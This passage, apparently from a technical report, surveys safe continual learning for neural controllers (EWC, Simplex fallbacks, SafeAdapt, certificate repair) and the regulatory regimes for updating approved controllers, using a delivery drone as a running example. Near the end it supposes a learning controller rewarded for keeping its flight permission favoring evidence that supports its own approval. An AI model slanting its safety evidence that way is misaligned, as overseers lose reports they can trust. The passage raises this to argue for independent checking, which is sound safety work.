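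A wrong thrust estimate could still cause an accident. If the drone has lost 15 percent of its thrust but the estimated loss is only 10 percent, the monitor will switch at 2.6 metres and the drone will land at about 1.6 m/s, more than three times the safe speed. The company could let the thrust estimate fall during service but allow only a mechanic to raise it, after replacing the rotors. It should also use the estimate only in the monitor. If the landing controller used it to strengthen its commands, an estimate that was too low could cause the same kind of oscillation as in the X-15.

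Larger changes are much harder to test. If the last layer connects 64 internal signals to four motors, it has 260 parameters, including one constant for each motor. Even if each parameter could take only two values, there would be about $10^{78}$ combinations. The company can remove an adapter and return to the network it tested, although this doesn't undo any harm the adapter has already caused.

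### How elastic weight consolidation limits forgetting

Retraining a network can damage skills it already has, as in the example of the roof landings. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. A drone that learned to land with a broken rotor might land badly after a mechanic repaired the rotor.

*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) reduces forgetting by discouraging changes to the parameters that mattered most in earlier tasks. It works as follows:

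1. After the network has learned task A, save its parameters $\theta^*_A$ and a sample of $N$ states and actions.
2. Estimate the importance of each parameter $\theta_i$ from how strongly it affects the probability $\pi$ of the sampled actions:

$$F_i\approx\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\log \pi(a_n\mid s_n;\theta^*_A)\right)^2$$

3. While training on task B, add a penalty to the usual training loss $\mathcal L_B$, which training tries to reduce:

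$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_B(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda=10$, changing a parameter of importance 4 by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.2, while the same change to a parameter of importance 0.01 adds 0.0005. Training therefore tends to change the less important parameters.

The EWC penalty discourages forgetting but doesn't prevent it, because a large enough reward on the new task can outweigh the penalty. EWC also protects old behavior whether or not that behavior was safe, so if a policy earned its reward by breaking a speed limit, EWC helps preserve the speeding.

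Safe-learning methods have the opposite weakness. *Constrained policy optimization* (CPO), for example, chooses each update to increase the reward in the machine's current conditions while keeping the expected number of violations there below a limit. It has no mechanism for preserving skills that the machine will need when earlier conditions return.

### Experiments with damaged robots

Coursey and colleagues (2025) tested this conflict on two simulated robots, a two-legged runner and a four-legged "ant". Each robot earned reward for moving forward but incurred a cost whenever it exceeded a speed limit. Every million steps, the researchers removed or restored legs and signaled the change to the learning program. They trained each method for 8 million steps with five random seeds.

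With the runner intact, CPO lost 47 percent of its reward on average between leaving this condition and returning to it. PPO with EWC lost only 26 percent, but its cost was 32 times as high. The researchers then tried *Safe EWC*, which subtracts five times the cost from the reward:

$$r_{\text{safe}}=r-5C$$

Safe EWC lost 20 percent and had a slightly lower cost than CPO. It was less effective with the back leg missing, where all three methods lost between 62 and 72 percent.

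On the ant, Safe EWC and PPO with EWC often did better when a condition returned than they had the last time it occurred. They learned more slowly than CPO and were still improving, so they had less to forget. A low forgetting score can therefore mean that a method hasn't learned much yet.

The 2026 experiments compared eight methods and added a robot arm that had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug. In the table, forgetting is the loss of reward when a condition returns, divided by the range of rewards during training. "Safety" methods limit violations, and "memory" methods reduce forgetting.

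| Method | Designed for | Runner's reward | Runner's forgetting | Runner's cost | Arm's success rate | Arm's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Neither | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,000 |
| CPO | Safety | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 69,000 |
| PPO-Lag | Safety | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 | 12% | 56,000 |
| CPPO-PID | Safety | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | 18,000 |
| PPO with EWC | Memory | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,000 |
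| Experience replay | Memory | 505 | 0.17 | 667 | ran out of memory | ran out of memory |
| Safe EWC | Both | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 25,000 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | Both | 2,067 | 0.22 | 6,294 | 79% | 126,000 |

Coursey and colleagues conclude that existing methods generally fail to combine safety with memory. The table supports that conclusion, but the difference between the two groups of methods is not clear-cut. On the runner, EWC on its own and the safety method CPPO-PID both forgot as much as plain PPO, and only CPO forgot much more. The results also varied widely between the five seeds.

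Safe EWC has the best balance of cost and forgetting on the runner, but on the arm it completed only 14 percent of attempts. The arm was unlikely to knock over the mug because it barely tried to reach the button. Cost-Fisher EWC protects parameters associated with costly behavior less, so that later training can change them. This made almost no difference to safety, perhaps because letting a network forget unsafe behavior doesn't teach it safer behavior.

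The researchers also tried adding the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The reported results are identical to those for EWC without a safety penalty, probably because the calculation treated the recorded cost as a fixed number, so adding it didn't affect the parameter updates.

In service, the timing of the violations matters as much as their total. CPO's violations rose sharply when the arm's task changed from the faucet to the button, even though the rule about the mug stayed the same. They rose again when the button task returned. A drone that learned this way would be most dangerous just after something had broken.

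At best, all eight methods limit violations on average, and accidents happen during their training. That is acceptable in a simulator, but a machine in service needs something to block a dangerous command before it takes effect.

### Neural Simplex

A fallback controller can provide that protection while the main controller learns. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues) extended Simplex with a module that retrains the neural network after each takeover.

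Their simulated rover drove toward a target among obstacles. Before carrying out a command from the network, the monitor simulated its effect one step ahead. The fallback took over if the rover would be closer to an obstacle than

$$0.2+\frac{v^2}{2\times1.6}+0.01\ \text{metres}$$

where $v$ is the speed. The three terms are a safety margin, the braking distance and an allowance for gaps between the sensors. At the top speed of 0.8 m/s, this distance is 0.41 metres. The fallback returned control to the network only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away.

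While the fallback was driving, the network kept proposing commands, and a simulation predicted the result of each one. A command that would have triggered a takeover received a penalty of 20,000 points, and the network trained on that example. It never trained on the fallback's commands, because the researchers expected it to copy the fallback's cautious driving if it did.

A separate test with a simulated pendulum supported this choice. The researchers trained some policies on the safe commands that replaced their dangerous ones, and others on the dangerous commands themselves, with a penalty. In 1,000 test runs each, the policies trained on replacements produced a dangerous command every time, and the policies trained with penalties never did. A policy trained only on corrected commands may never learn to avoid dangerous ones.

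The rover made 10,000 trips in service, 456 of which included a takeover, and these led to about 71,000 training updates. The researchers then tested the network without the fallback on 1,000 new starting positions:

| Result in 1,000 trips | Before | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 updates | After 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous command | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
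| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |

Another 3 million steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because the updates concentrated on situations that had caused trouble. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the improvement might be smaller if they were elsewhere.

Phan and colleagues also tested a simulated artificial pancreas, in which the fallback turns off the insulin pump. They deliberately undertrained the network. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

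The machine is guaranteed never to enter an unsafe state, however badly the network learns, if it has a verified fallback, a correct monitor, complete information about its state and an accurate prediction of its next step. The rover's guarantee also relies on assumptions about the shapes of the obstacles. These safeguards do not make the network itself safe, and the retrained rover network still gave a dangerous command in eight of the 1,000 trips.

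### A teacher that corrects the learner

In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024) use the fallback's commands for training as well as protection. They call the neural controller the student and the fallback the teacher. The student's command is the sum of a learned part and a fixed part that engineers calculate from a model of the machine.

Like Nesti and colleagues' pendulum, the system has an instability index, $s^{\mathsf T}Ps$, where $s$ is the machine's state. The machine is safe while the index is at most 1. The system works as follows:

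1. The teacher takes over when the index reaches a lower threshold, which was 0.65 in the test on a real robot.
2. It steers the machine toward a safer state for a set number of steps.
3. During those steps, the system replaces the student's learned command in the training data with the teacher's command minus the fixed part. The sum of the student's two parts would then have equalled the teacher's command.
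4. The student takes over again and continues to learn.

The teacher's control is based on a proof that an error measure shrinks by at least a factor $\beta$ at every step. To reduce this measure from $E$ to $\delta$, the teacher needs at most

$$\tau=\left\lceil\frac{\ln(\delta/E)}{\ln\beta}\right\rceil$$

steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. If $\beta=0.8$ and the error has to fall by 90 percent, the teacher needs 11 steps. The proof also shows that the machine stays inside its safe region during this time.

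Cao and colleagues say the system is safe at every stage of learning and can learn to tolerate "unknown unknowns", events nobody predicted. But the proof requires a known limit on how fast the difference between the teacher's model and the real machine can grow in the region where the teacher works. A broken leg or a collision could exceed that limit. The proof also covers only the time when the teacher is in control. The monitor checks only the machine's present state, not the effect of the next command, so the gap between 0.65 and 1 must be wide enough to absorb one bad command from the student.

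The researchers tested the system on a simulated pendulum on a cart and on a real four-legged robot. They trained the robot's policy in simulation to walk at 0.6 m/s, then set the real robot a target of 0.35 m/s. The unchanged policy broke the safety limits, and so did a version that continued learning without a teacher. With the teacher, the robot stayed within its limits in all the reported runs. After 20 runs of 15 seconds, the researchers switched off the teacher, and the robot still walked safely under the student's control.

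Those runs total only five minutes, which is enough to show that the idea works on real hardware but not enough to show much about rare failures. The teacher also has to solve a new set of equations as the robot moves. The researchers used a solver fast enough for this, although they had found another to be more reliable.

Learning from the teacher's commands worked here, whereas learning from replacement commands failed in Phan and colleagues' pendulum test. The reward may explain the difference. Cao and colleagues reward every step that takes the machine closer to the center of its safe region, so the student gets information about safety even when it isn't penalized for a mistake. None of these studies compares the two approaches on the same machine.

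### Keeping updates inside a proven region

A fallback blocks unsafe commands but doesn't stop the network from forgetting how to act safely. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) addresses this by restricting the network's parameters. It looks for a range around each parameter's current value so that the network stays safe on the old task as long as every parameter is within its range. Any algorithm can then train the network on a new task, provided that its updates keep the parameters within those ranges.

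The method has three steps:

1. List every state in which at least one action is unsafe, and record the safe actions for that state.
2. Calculate the largest ranges that are provably safe. A program propagates the ranges through the network layer by layer. For example, if a parameter lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input is 2, their product lies between 1.8 and 2.2. At the last layer, this gives a lower limit on the probability of the safe actions.
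3. After each training update $g$, move any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest edge:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\text{clip}(\theta+\eta g,\ \theta_{\text{old}}-\alpha,\ \theta_{\text{old}}+\alpha)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\theta_{\text{old}}$ holds the original parameters and $\alpha$ is the permitted change.

If a state has $M$ safe actions, their combined probability must exceed $M/(M+1)$. With two safe actions, the threshold is two-thirds, so at least one of them has a probability above one-third, and the unsafe actions together have less than one-third. The most probable action is therefore safe, and the controller always chooses that one in service.

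The researchers tested this on *Frozen Lake*, a game in which a program must cross a small grid without falling into holes. After learning one lake, the program trained on another with holes in different places. The table shows its performance afterwards, averaged over ten seeds.

| Method | Safe trips on the old lake | Reached the goal on the old lake | Reached the goal on the new lake |
|---|---|---|---|
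| Ordinary training | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| EWC | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 90% | 100% |

EWC reduced forgetting, but its penalty couldn't guarantee safety. SafeAdapt's limits are absolute, so a larger reward can't override them. On a larger lake with 64 squares, SafeAdapt remained perfectly safe on the old task but did slightly worse than the other methods on the new one, because the permitted ranges limited how much it could learn.

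The guarantee applies only to the old task, so the controller may be unsafe on the new one, and there may be no policy inside the ranges that can perform it. The guarantee also requires a finite number of states, a complete list of unsafe actions and a starting policy that already passes the test. A drone doesn't have a finite number of states, because its speed and position vary continuously, and even a coarse division of the InnoCube satellite's 39 inputs gave 550 billion combinations. Anisimov and colleagues leave continuous systems to future work, and note that the ranges may become too narrow for larger networks.

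### Repairing a safety proof around a new obstacle

A new hazard can appear even when the drone hasn't changed, such as an antenna a customer has put up beside a landing pad. An existing proof that the drone avoids known obstacles wouldn't cover the antenna. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to repair such a proof only in the area around the new obstacle.

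The proof takes the form of a *barrier certificate*, a function $B$ that gives every state a number and meets three conditions:

- $B\le0$ in every permitted starting state.
- $B>0$ in every unsafe state.
- $B(\text{next state})\le\lambda B(\text{current state})$ from every state that isn't unsafe, where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1.

A machine that starts with $B\le0$ therefore never reaches a state with $B>0$, so it never reaches an unsafe state. In Lv and colleagues' method, $B$ is itself a neural network, separate from the controller.

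When an obstacle appears, the program draws a box around it and tries the smallest change first, which is to recalculate only the last layer of the certificate by solving a linear program, a fast type of optimization. If that fails, it also adjusts the controller inside the box. If that fails too, it retrains both the controller and the certificate there. Finally, it checks that the machine can enter and leave the box without invalidating the proof.

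The researchers tested four simulated systems with five new obstacles each, and the repair succeeded every time. These are the times for the first obstacle:

| System | Local repair | Complete retraining |
|---|---|---|
| B1, a standard control problem | 68 seconds | 1,516 seconds |
| B2, another control problem | 50 seconds | 1,310 seconds |
| Car climbing a hill | 322 seconds | 1,114 seconds |
| Pendulum | 932 seconds | failed within two hours |

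Lv and colleagues report that repair was on average 17.3 times faster than retraining in the three cases where retraining succeeded. The ratios in their table for those cases were about 22, 26 and 3.5. Repairs for later obstacles usually took less than 90 seconds because the program could reuse earlier repairs. After all five obstacles, the repaired controllers earned on average 16 percent less reward than the original ones.

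The size of the box affects the repair. For the car and the pendulum, the repair failed with a box 60 percent of the usual size because there was too little room to avoid the obstacle. A box 40 percent larger than usual required local retraining. The researchers suggest starting with a box twice the size of the obstacle.

They also compared the method with a *shield*, which checks commands during operation and replaces unsafe ones. Over 200 runs of B1 with three new obstacles, repair and operation together took 96 seconds of computing, while the shield took 573. All the runs with the repaired controller succeeded, as did 97 percent of those with the shield. A shield is better for an obstacle that will soon move away, such as a person crossing the pad, because a repair would be out of date by the time it finished.

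The guarantee requires an accurate model of the machine and correct information about the obstacle's position. It also requires known limits on how quickly the machine's behavior, the controller and the certificate can change between nearby states. The program checks a grid of states and uses these limits to cover the gaps between them. With 100 grid points for each quantity, a system with two quantities has 10,000 points, and one with six has a trillion. The method may therefore be too slow for a drone unless engineers can simplify the problem.

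The proof protects the machine only once its repair is complete. The pendulum's first repair took more than 15 minutes, but the drone's battery might last only a few more minutes, so the drone would have to leave or use its fallback. The company could send the repaired controller to the whole fleet later.

### Current practice

Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) report in their September survey, *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, that developers still typically train a humanoid robot's learned controller before release and then freeze it. The researchers expect this to become a problem as robots work for years in changing surroundings, their parts wear out, and users want them to do new tasks.

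Where researchers do let humanoids learn after release, they increasingly confine the changes to small, removable modules and leave the main network alone. They are also starting to check updates with *world models*, learned simulators that predict the result of an action, instead of having people check them. This could be much faster, but world models can predict success for actions that would fail (see the earlier section on rare failures), and an update that exploits such an error could pass the check.

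In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues find that existing systems have no explicit rule to prevent an update from removing a safety-critical skill. For example, an update that teaches a humanoid to carry boxes faster could make it worse at catching itself when it trips. They also find that current safeguards largely overlook changes to the robot's body, and that there is no standard test for robots that keep changing.

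SafeAdapt enforces such a rule, but so far only in small grid games. Industry also uses more cautious forms of adaptation than the humanoids in the survey do. NASA says the adaptive control system it adopted for its Space Launch System rocket borrows ideas from the X-15. Controllers at some plants, such as the one in Yokkaichi, have worked without learning in service.

Nguyen and colleagues propose measuring four things over a robot's service life: how quickly it adapts, how much it forgets, how much performance it loses while adapting, and how often updates make it less safe. The drone company could measure the last by running every update through a fixed set of old landing scenarios. If it required 300,000 simulated landings without a dangerous failure before each update took effect, the controller could change at most once every 36 hours. The company would then be retraining the controller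 on a very short schedule and keeping it frozen between updates.

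## What regulators require when an approved controller changes

Suppose the drone company has retrained its network for roof landings, and tests show that it is better than the old one. The regulator's approval still covers only the old network, because the evidence behind it came from that version. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that changing a US medical device after approval usually requires a further submission. Other industries have similar rules.

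That suits a product that changes once in ten years. A company that retrains a network twice a year could spend much of its time waiting for approval while its machines run a version with known faults. Alternatively, the company and the regulator can agree beforehand which changes are allowed and which tests each must pass. Medical regulators have taken this approach furthest.

### Medical devices

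The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls such an agreement a *predetermined change control plan*. Congress gave it explicit authority to accept these plans in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for a device that uses AI should contain, and the FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts:

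1. The *description of modifications* lists a small number of specific changes. It gives their expected frequency, whether every device gets the same change, and whether a person or the software itself puts the change into effect.
2. The *modification protocol* covers the collection of new data, the method of retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the installation of the update. It should also explain how the manufacturer will tell users, watch for problems and, where possible, return to an earlier version.
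3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, the effect of one change on another, and the effect of all of them together.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that the share of real emergencies detected stays within a set margin of the original device's. The manufacturer should test each new version against both the original and the previous version, so that small losses don't add up over several updates.

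If a new version fails its tests, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not install that version. The manufacturer may test again if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable when a test rig breaks, but a manufacturer that finds an excuse to retest after every failure will eventually pass an inadequate version by luck.

A plan can't change the device's intended use, the purpose for which the FDA authorized it. In the alarm example, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins. The plan contained no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission before it can claim this ability. In another example, a manufacturer makes a planned change to software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol.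 That also requires a new submission. Revising the plan generally does too, and a manufacturer that departs from its plan risks seizure of the device or a court order.

The guidance covers devices that keep learning in use. The FDA will consider plans in which software installs its own changes, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far those changes can go. It acknowledges that such devices are more complex to assess. In all six of the guidance's worked examples, the manufacturer makes the change rather than the software.

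Few companies have used the option. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4 percent, had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers suspect barriers that nobody has identified yet. One may be that a manufacturer has to know what it will want to change, and how to test the change, before the first version has been used with many patients.

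Other countries are considering similar plans. The IMDRF, an international forum of medical regulators, offers a common template in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the template applies only to software and keeps changes within the original intended use. Some countries may let manufacturers make minor revisions to a plan without new approval.

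The FDA is also asking whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The question concerns generative AI, and the proposal isn't yet policy. If the FDA adopted it, approval would work more like the staged release described earlier, with evidence from operation replacing some of the evidence that now comes from tests.

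### Road vehicles

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, governs vehicle software updates in the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan. The manufacturer first needs an approved system for managing updates, whose certificate lasts at most three years. For each update, the manufacturer then has to work out and record whether the change affects anything the authorities approved, adds a function, or touches another system needed for safe driving. If the update affects an approved characteristic, the manufacturer has to go back to the approval authority before releasing it.

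The regulation also requires a vehicle to return to its previous software or go into a safe state if an over-the-air update fails halfway. Manufacturers can give the software covered by each approval an identification number, which changes when the approval does, so that an inspector can check which version a vehicle is running.

These rules work well for a frozen controller but poorly for one that keeps learning, because the regulation treats an update as a package that takes the software to a new version. A car that adjusted its own network every evening would receive no package, and after a month no two cars with the same number would have the same software.

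In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, so no federal official approves an update beforehand. A manufacturer that later finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and repair it free of charge. Because repairs don't need prior approval, they can be made quickly, as when Waymo corrected its school-bus fault before filing the recall. But the regulator may first learn of a bad update from its effects on the road.

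### Aviation

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates *learned* AI, which stays fixed after training, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in operation. The FAA expects the two to need different kinds of assurance. Engineers can test a learned system as one version and put any replacement through the normal process for design changes. A learning system keeps changing after the FAA has examined it, so the aircraft may later behave differently.

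The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is addressing machine learning in stages. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only systems that assist people or work alongside them and that stop learning before approval. In November 2025, EASA turned much of this into a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, but left reinforcement learning for later. This first stage excludes a reinforcement-learning network that lands a drone by itself, both because of how it learned and because no pilot shares the task.

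Industry and regulators have also been writing a joint technical standard since 2019, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It would give manufacturers an agreed process for developing machine-learning systems and showing that they are fit for an aircraft. A draft opened for public comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), give June 2026 as the planned publication date. The standard was not published by then, and the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft due by December 31, 2026.

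The same page lists a separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, due on June 30, 2027. A team that wants to certify a controller of this kind therefore has to agree its methods with the authority case by case, and should schedule time for that. Even after the standard is published, the team will probably have to add evidence specific to reinforcement learning, such as whether the reward and the simulator were right.

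### Machinery and high-risk AI in the European Union

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027. It requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and perform a safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when somebody reaches into its path. The manufacturer's own declaration that the system complies isn't enough.

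The regulation also restricts what the machine may learn. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. The machine must also stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. The machine must keep a record of each version of safety software for five years after that version is uploaded.

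These rules give engineers a good reason to separate learning from the safety function. A warehouse robot could learn faster routes while a fixed, verified monitor stopped it near people, much as in the Simplex designs described earlier. Only the monitor would then perform the safety function. However, the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is less clear how the rules apply to a monitor containing a neural network that was trained before sale and then frozen.

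The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. High-risk systems include safety components in some products that need outside assessment, and in the supply of water, gas and electricity.

Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documents for the first assessment. This resembles the FDA's plan, but the Act is much less specific about what the description must contain.

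The allowance is most useful for the smallest kinds of learning, because engineers can test the full range of one learned number but not every future policy. For example, a pump controller in a water network might learn only how much its pumps have worn.

None of this binds providers yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI inside regulated products. Cars and aircraft, including drones that need certification, stay mainly under their own laws, and future amendments are meant to bring those laws into line with the Act.

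### One drone update under two regimes

The retrained landing network can show how much the choice of regime matters. Suppose first that the drone company had a change plan like the FDA's. (No aviation authority offers it one, so this part is hypothetical.) The plan might allow up to two retrained networks a year, identical on every drone, and require each one to:

- complete 300,000 new simulated landings without a dangerous failure;
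- need the fallback no more than a tenth more often than the original controller on ordinary landings;
- make 1,800 field landings, some of them on roofs, without a dangerous failure.

The original needs the fallback in 0.2 percent of ordinary landings, so to pass the second test the new network has to stay below 0.22 percent. If their true rates are equal, the company needs about 620,000 simulated landings with each to have an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that the new network is below the limit. These simulations take six days in total, and the field landings take six weeks. If the network passes every test, the company can begin the staged release at once and keep the results for inspection.

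Now suppose the drone has an FAA type certificate, which approves its design. Under US rules, a design change is minor only if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. A network that lands the drone differently would probably be a major change. The company could run the same tests, but the FAA would have to accept the results before the fleet could use the network.

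| Situation | Plan modeled on the FDA's | Aircraft type certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Roofs are within the approved use, and the network passes every test | Release without a new submission | Probably a major change, so the FAA reviews the evidence first |
| The approval covers only pads on the ground | New submission, however good the network is | Major change, plus approval for the new kind of landing |
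| The company replaces a planned test with another | Probably a new submission | The company has to persuade the FAA that the new test is adequate |
| The network keeps learning in flight | Possible in principle, within stated limits | No agreed method of approval |

The plan saves the company from waiting for the regulator's answer after it finishes its tests. If each answer took three months, a company making two updates a year without the plan would spend half of every year waiting. The wait wouldn't necessarily endanger anybody, because the conventional controller can keep handling roofs.

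A plan also sets the pass marks before anyone has seen the results, which makes a bad result harder to explain away. But a plan can miss a fault that nobody thought to test for. Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, came from a new prediction system interacting with an older feature. An impact assessment should look for such interactions, but a reviewer who sees the finished update may find one that the plan missed. The case for outside review of the drone's first few updates seems stronger the less people know about how retraining its network can go wrong.

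### The argument behind an approval

Whichever regime applies, the company has to explain why its tests justify the release. Many industries do this in a *safety case*, which links each claim about safety to the evidence for it. The drone's main claim is that it fails dangerously at most once in 100,000 landings. This is supported by two smaller claims. One is that the learned controller fails at most once in 600 landings, based on 1,800 field landings without a failure. The other is that the fallback rescues at least 99.4 percent of those failures, based on 500 successful rescues in a row.

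With the argument laid out like this, the company can trace which claims an update affects. The old network made the 1,800 landings, so the first claim loses its direct evidence. The tests of the drone's brakes still hold, because the motors and the fallback are the same. But the 99.4 percent figure may no longer hold, because a new controller can fail in ways that the same monitor handles worse, as Terrosi and colleagues found with simulated cars. The company therefore has to replay the new network's failures with the unchanged fallback on.

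Bragg and Habli propose a structure for systems that change through reinforcement learning. Their main claim, that the system is acceptably safe, depends on four others:

1. The system is in a safe configuration now.
2. It can change its behavior safely in response to rewards and penalties, without introducing a new hazard.
3. If it can't do that, it can move safely to a fail-safe state.
4. The fail-safe state is itself safe.

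For the drone, the tests of the current version support the first claim, and the monitor and fallback support the last two. The second claim is the hardest to support. When the company retrains on the ground, it can test the result before any drone uses it. If the network learned in flight, each change would need evidence before the drone acted on it, and the methods in the previous section provide that only for small changes or simple tasks. Bragg and Habli's structure sets out the four claims a company must prove, but they leave the evidence for them to later work.

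They also warn against forbidding almost all learning just to make the second claim easy to support. A tightly restricted system may never discover a safer way to act, and if its designers were too pessimistic about what is safe, it will stay too cautious. This is a fair point about training in simulation, where mistakes hurt nobody, but it is weaker for a drone flying over somebody's garden, because the company can let a copy explore in the simulator and install what it learns.

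UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. The standard lists many topics that the case must address and calls for the developer to choose indicators that would reveal a false claim, but it sets no maximum failure rate. Suppose the drone's safety case claims that the fallback takes over no more than once in 500 landings. On roofs, it took over once in 40. Nobody was hurt, but the claim is false for roofs, and the company has to correct either the drone or the safety case.

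### Safety cases that change with the evidence

A safety case written once and filed away can go out of date without anyone noticing, and even a recent one can miss a danger. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the aircraft's safety case, completed only a year or so before, had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Operating experience can therefore mislead people preparing a safety case if they treat it as general reassurance and don't ask which claim it supports.

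Bragg and Habli draw on earlier proposals for *dynamic safety cases*, in which confidence in each claim is recalculated during operation. Software can do some of this if the argument is formal enough, and people do the rest.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, develops a similar idea under the name *continuous assurance cases*. Each claim lists its evidence and the assumptions that keep the evidence valid. News from operation can then strengthen a claim, challenge it or invalidate it. For the drone, each of these would look different:

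- Another 20,000 clean landings in ordinary conditions strengthen the claim about ordinary landings and add nothing about roofs.
- A cluster of near misses on one type of pad challenges the claim that the simulator predicts near misses correctly.
- A new height sensor invalidates the tests of how quickly the monitor reacts to a bad reading, even if no landing has gone wrong.

If the agenda succeeds, a company could replace one component and repeat only the affected part of the argument. This works if the new component meets the same written requirements at its boundary with the rest of the system. A replacement height sensor with the same accuracy and delay might qualify. A retrained network is a poor candidate because its important properties, such as which rare failures remain, are hard to specify as requirements.

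The researchers also want proofs, test statistics and field records kept separate, not merged into one confidence score. This is sensible because a single score of 97 percent could hide that the proof assumes new rotors and the field record comes from dry weather. The researchers say the rules for how new evidence should change a claim still have to be developed, so this is not yet something a company can buy or a regulator can require.

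### Should a system write its own safety case?

If a controller changes faster than people can revise its safety argument, the system could produce its own argument and evidence. Bragg and Habli raise this possibility, which they call "highly contentious", because people may be unable to explain what a learning system does. They mention AlphaGo, the Go program whose developers couldn't explain many of its moves.

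The main objection is that the system's case for its own safety would repeat the system's errors. Suppose dirt blocks the height sensor, and the drone estimates its height as three metres when it touches the ground. A safety case based on the same readings would record a gentle approach. If training also rewarded the controller for keeping its permission to fly, it would have an incentive to favor evidence that supports approval. AMLAS-RL keeps the verification plan from the developers for the same reason.

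A defender could answer that people write bad safety cases too, as the Nimrod case shows, and that software can read logs without fatigue. The October 2026 agenda suggests a compromise in which AI drafts claims, tests and proofs, but a separate program or person must check them before they are accepted. A small program can check a long proof, so whatever wrote the proof doesn't have to be trusted. But the program can't check whether the proof covers the right conditions, so it could accept a proof about a drone model that leaves out wet grass.

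The drone company could have software count takeovers, compare the count with the claims in the safety case, and switch roof landings to the conventional controller as soon as a claim failed. Switching them back to the learned controller would need approval from someone outside the development team who has reviewed the evidence and can refuse.
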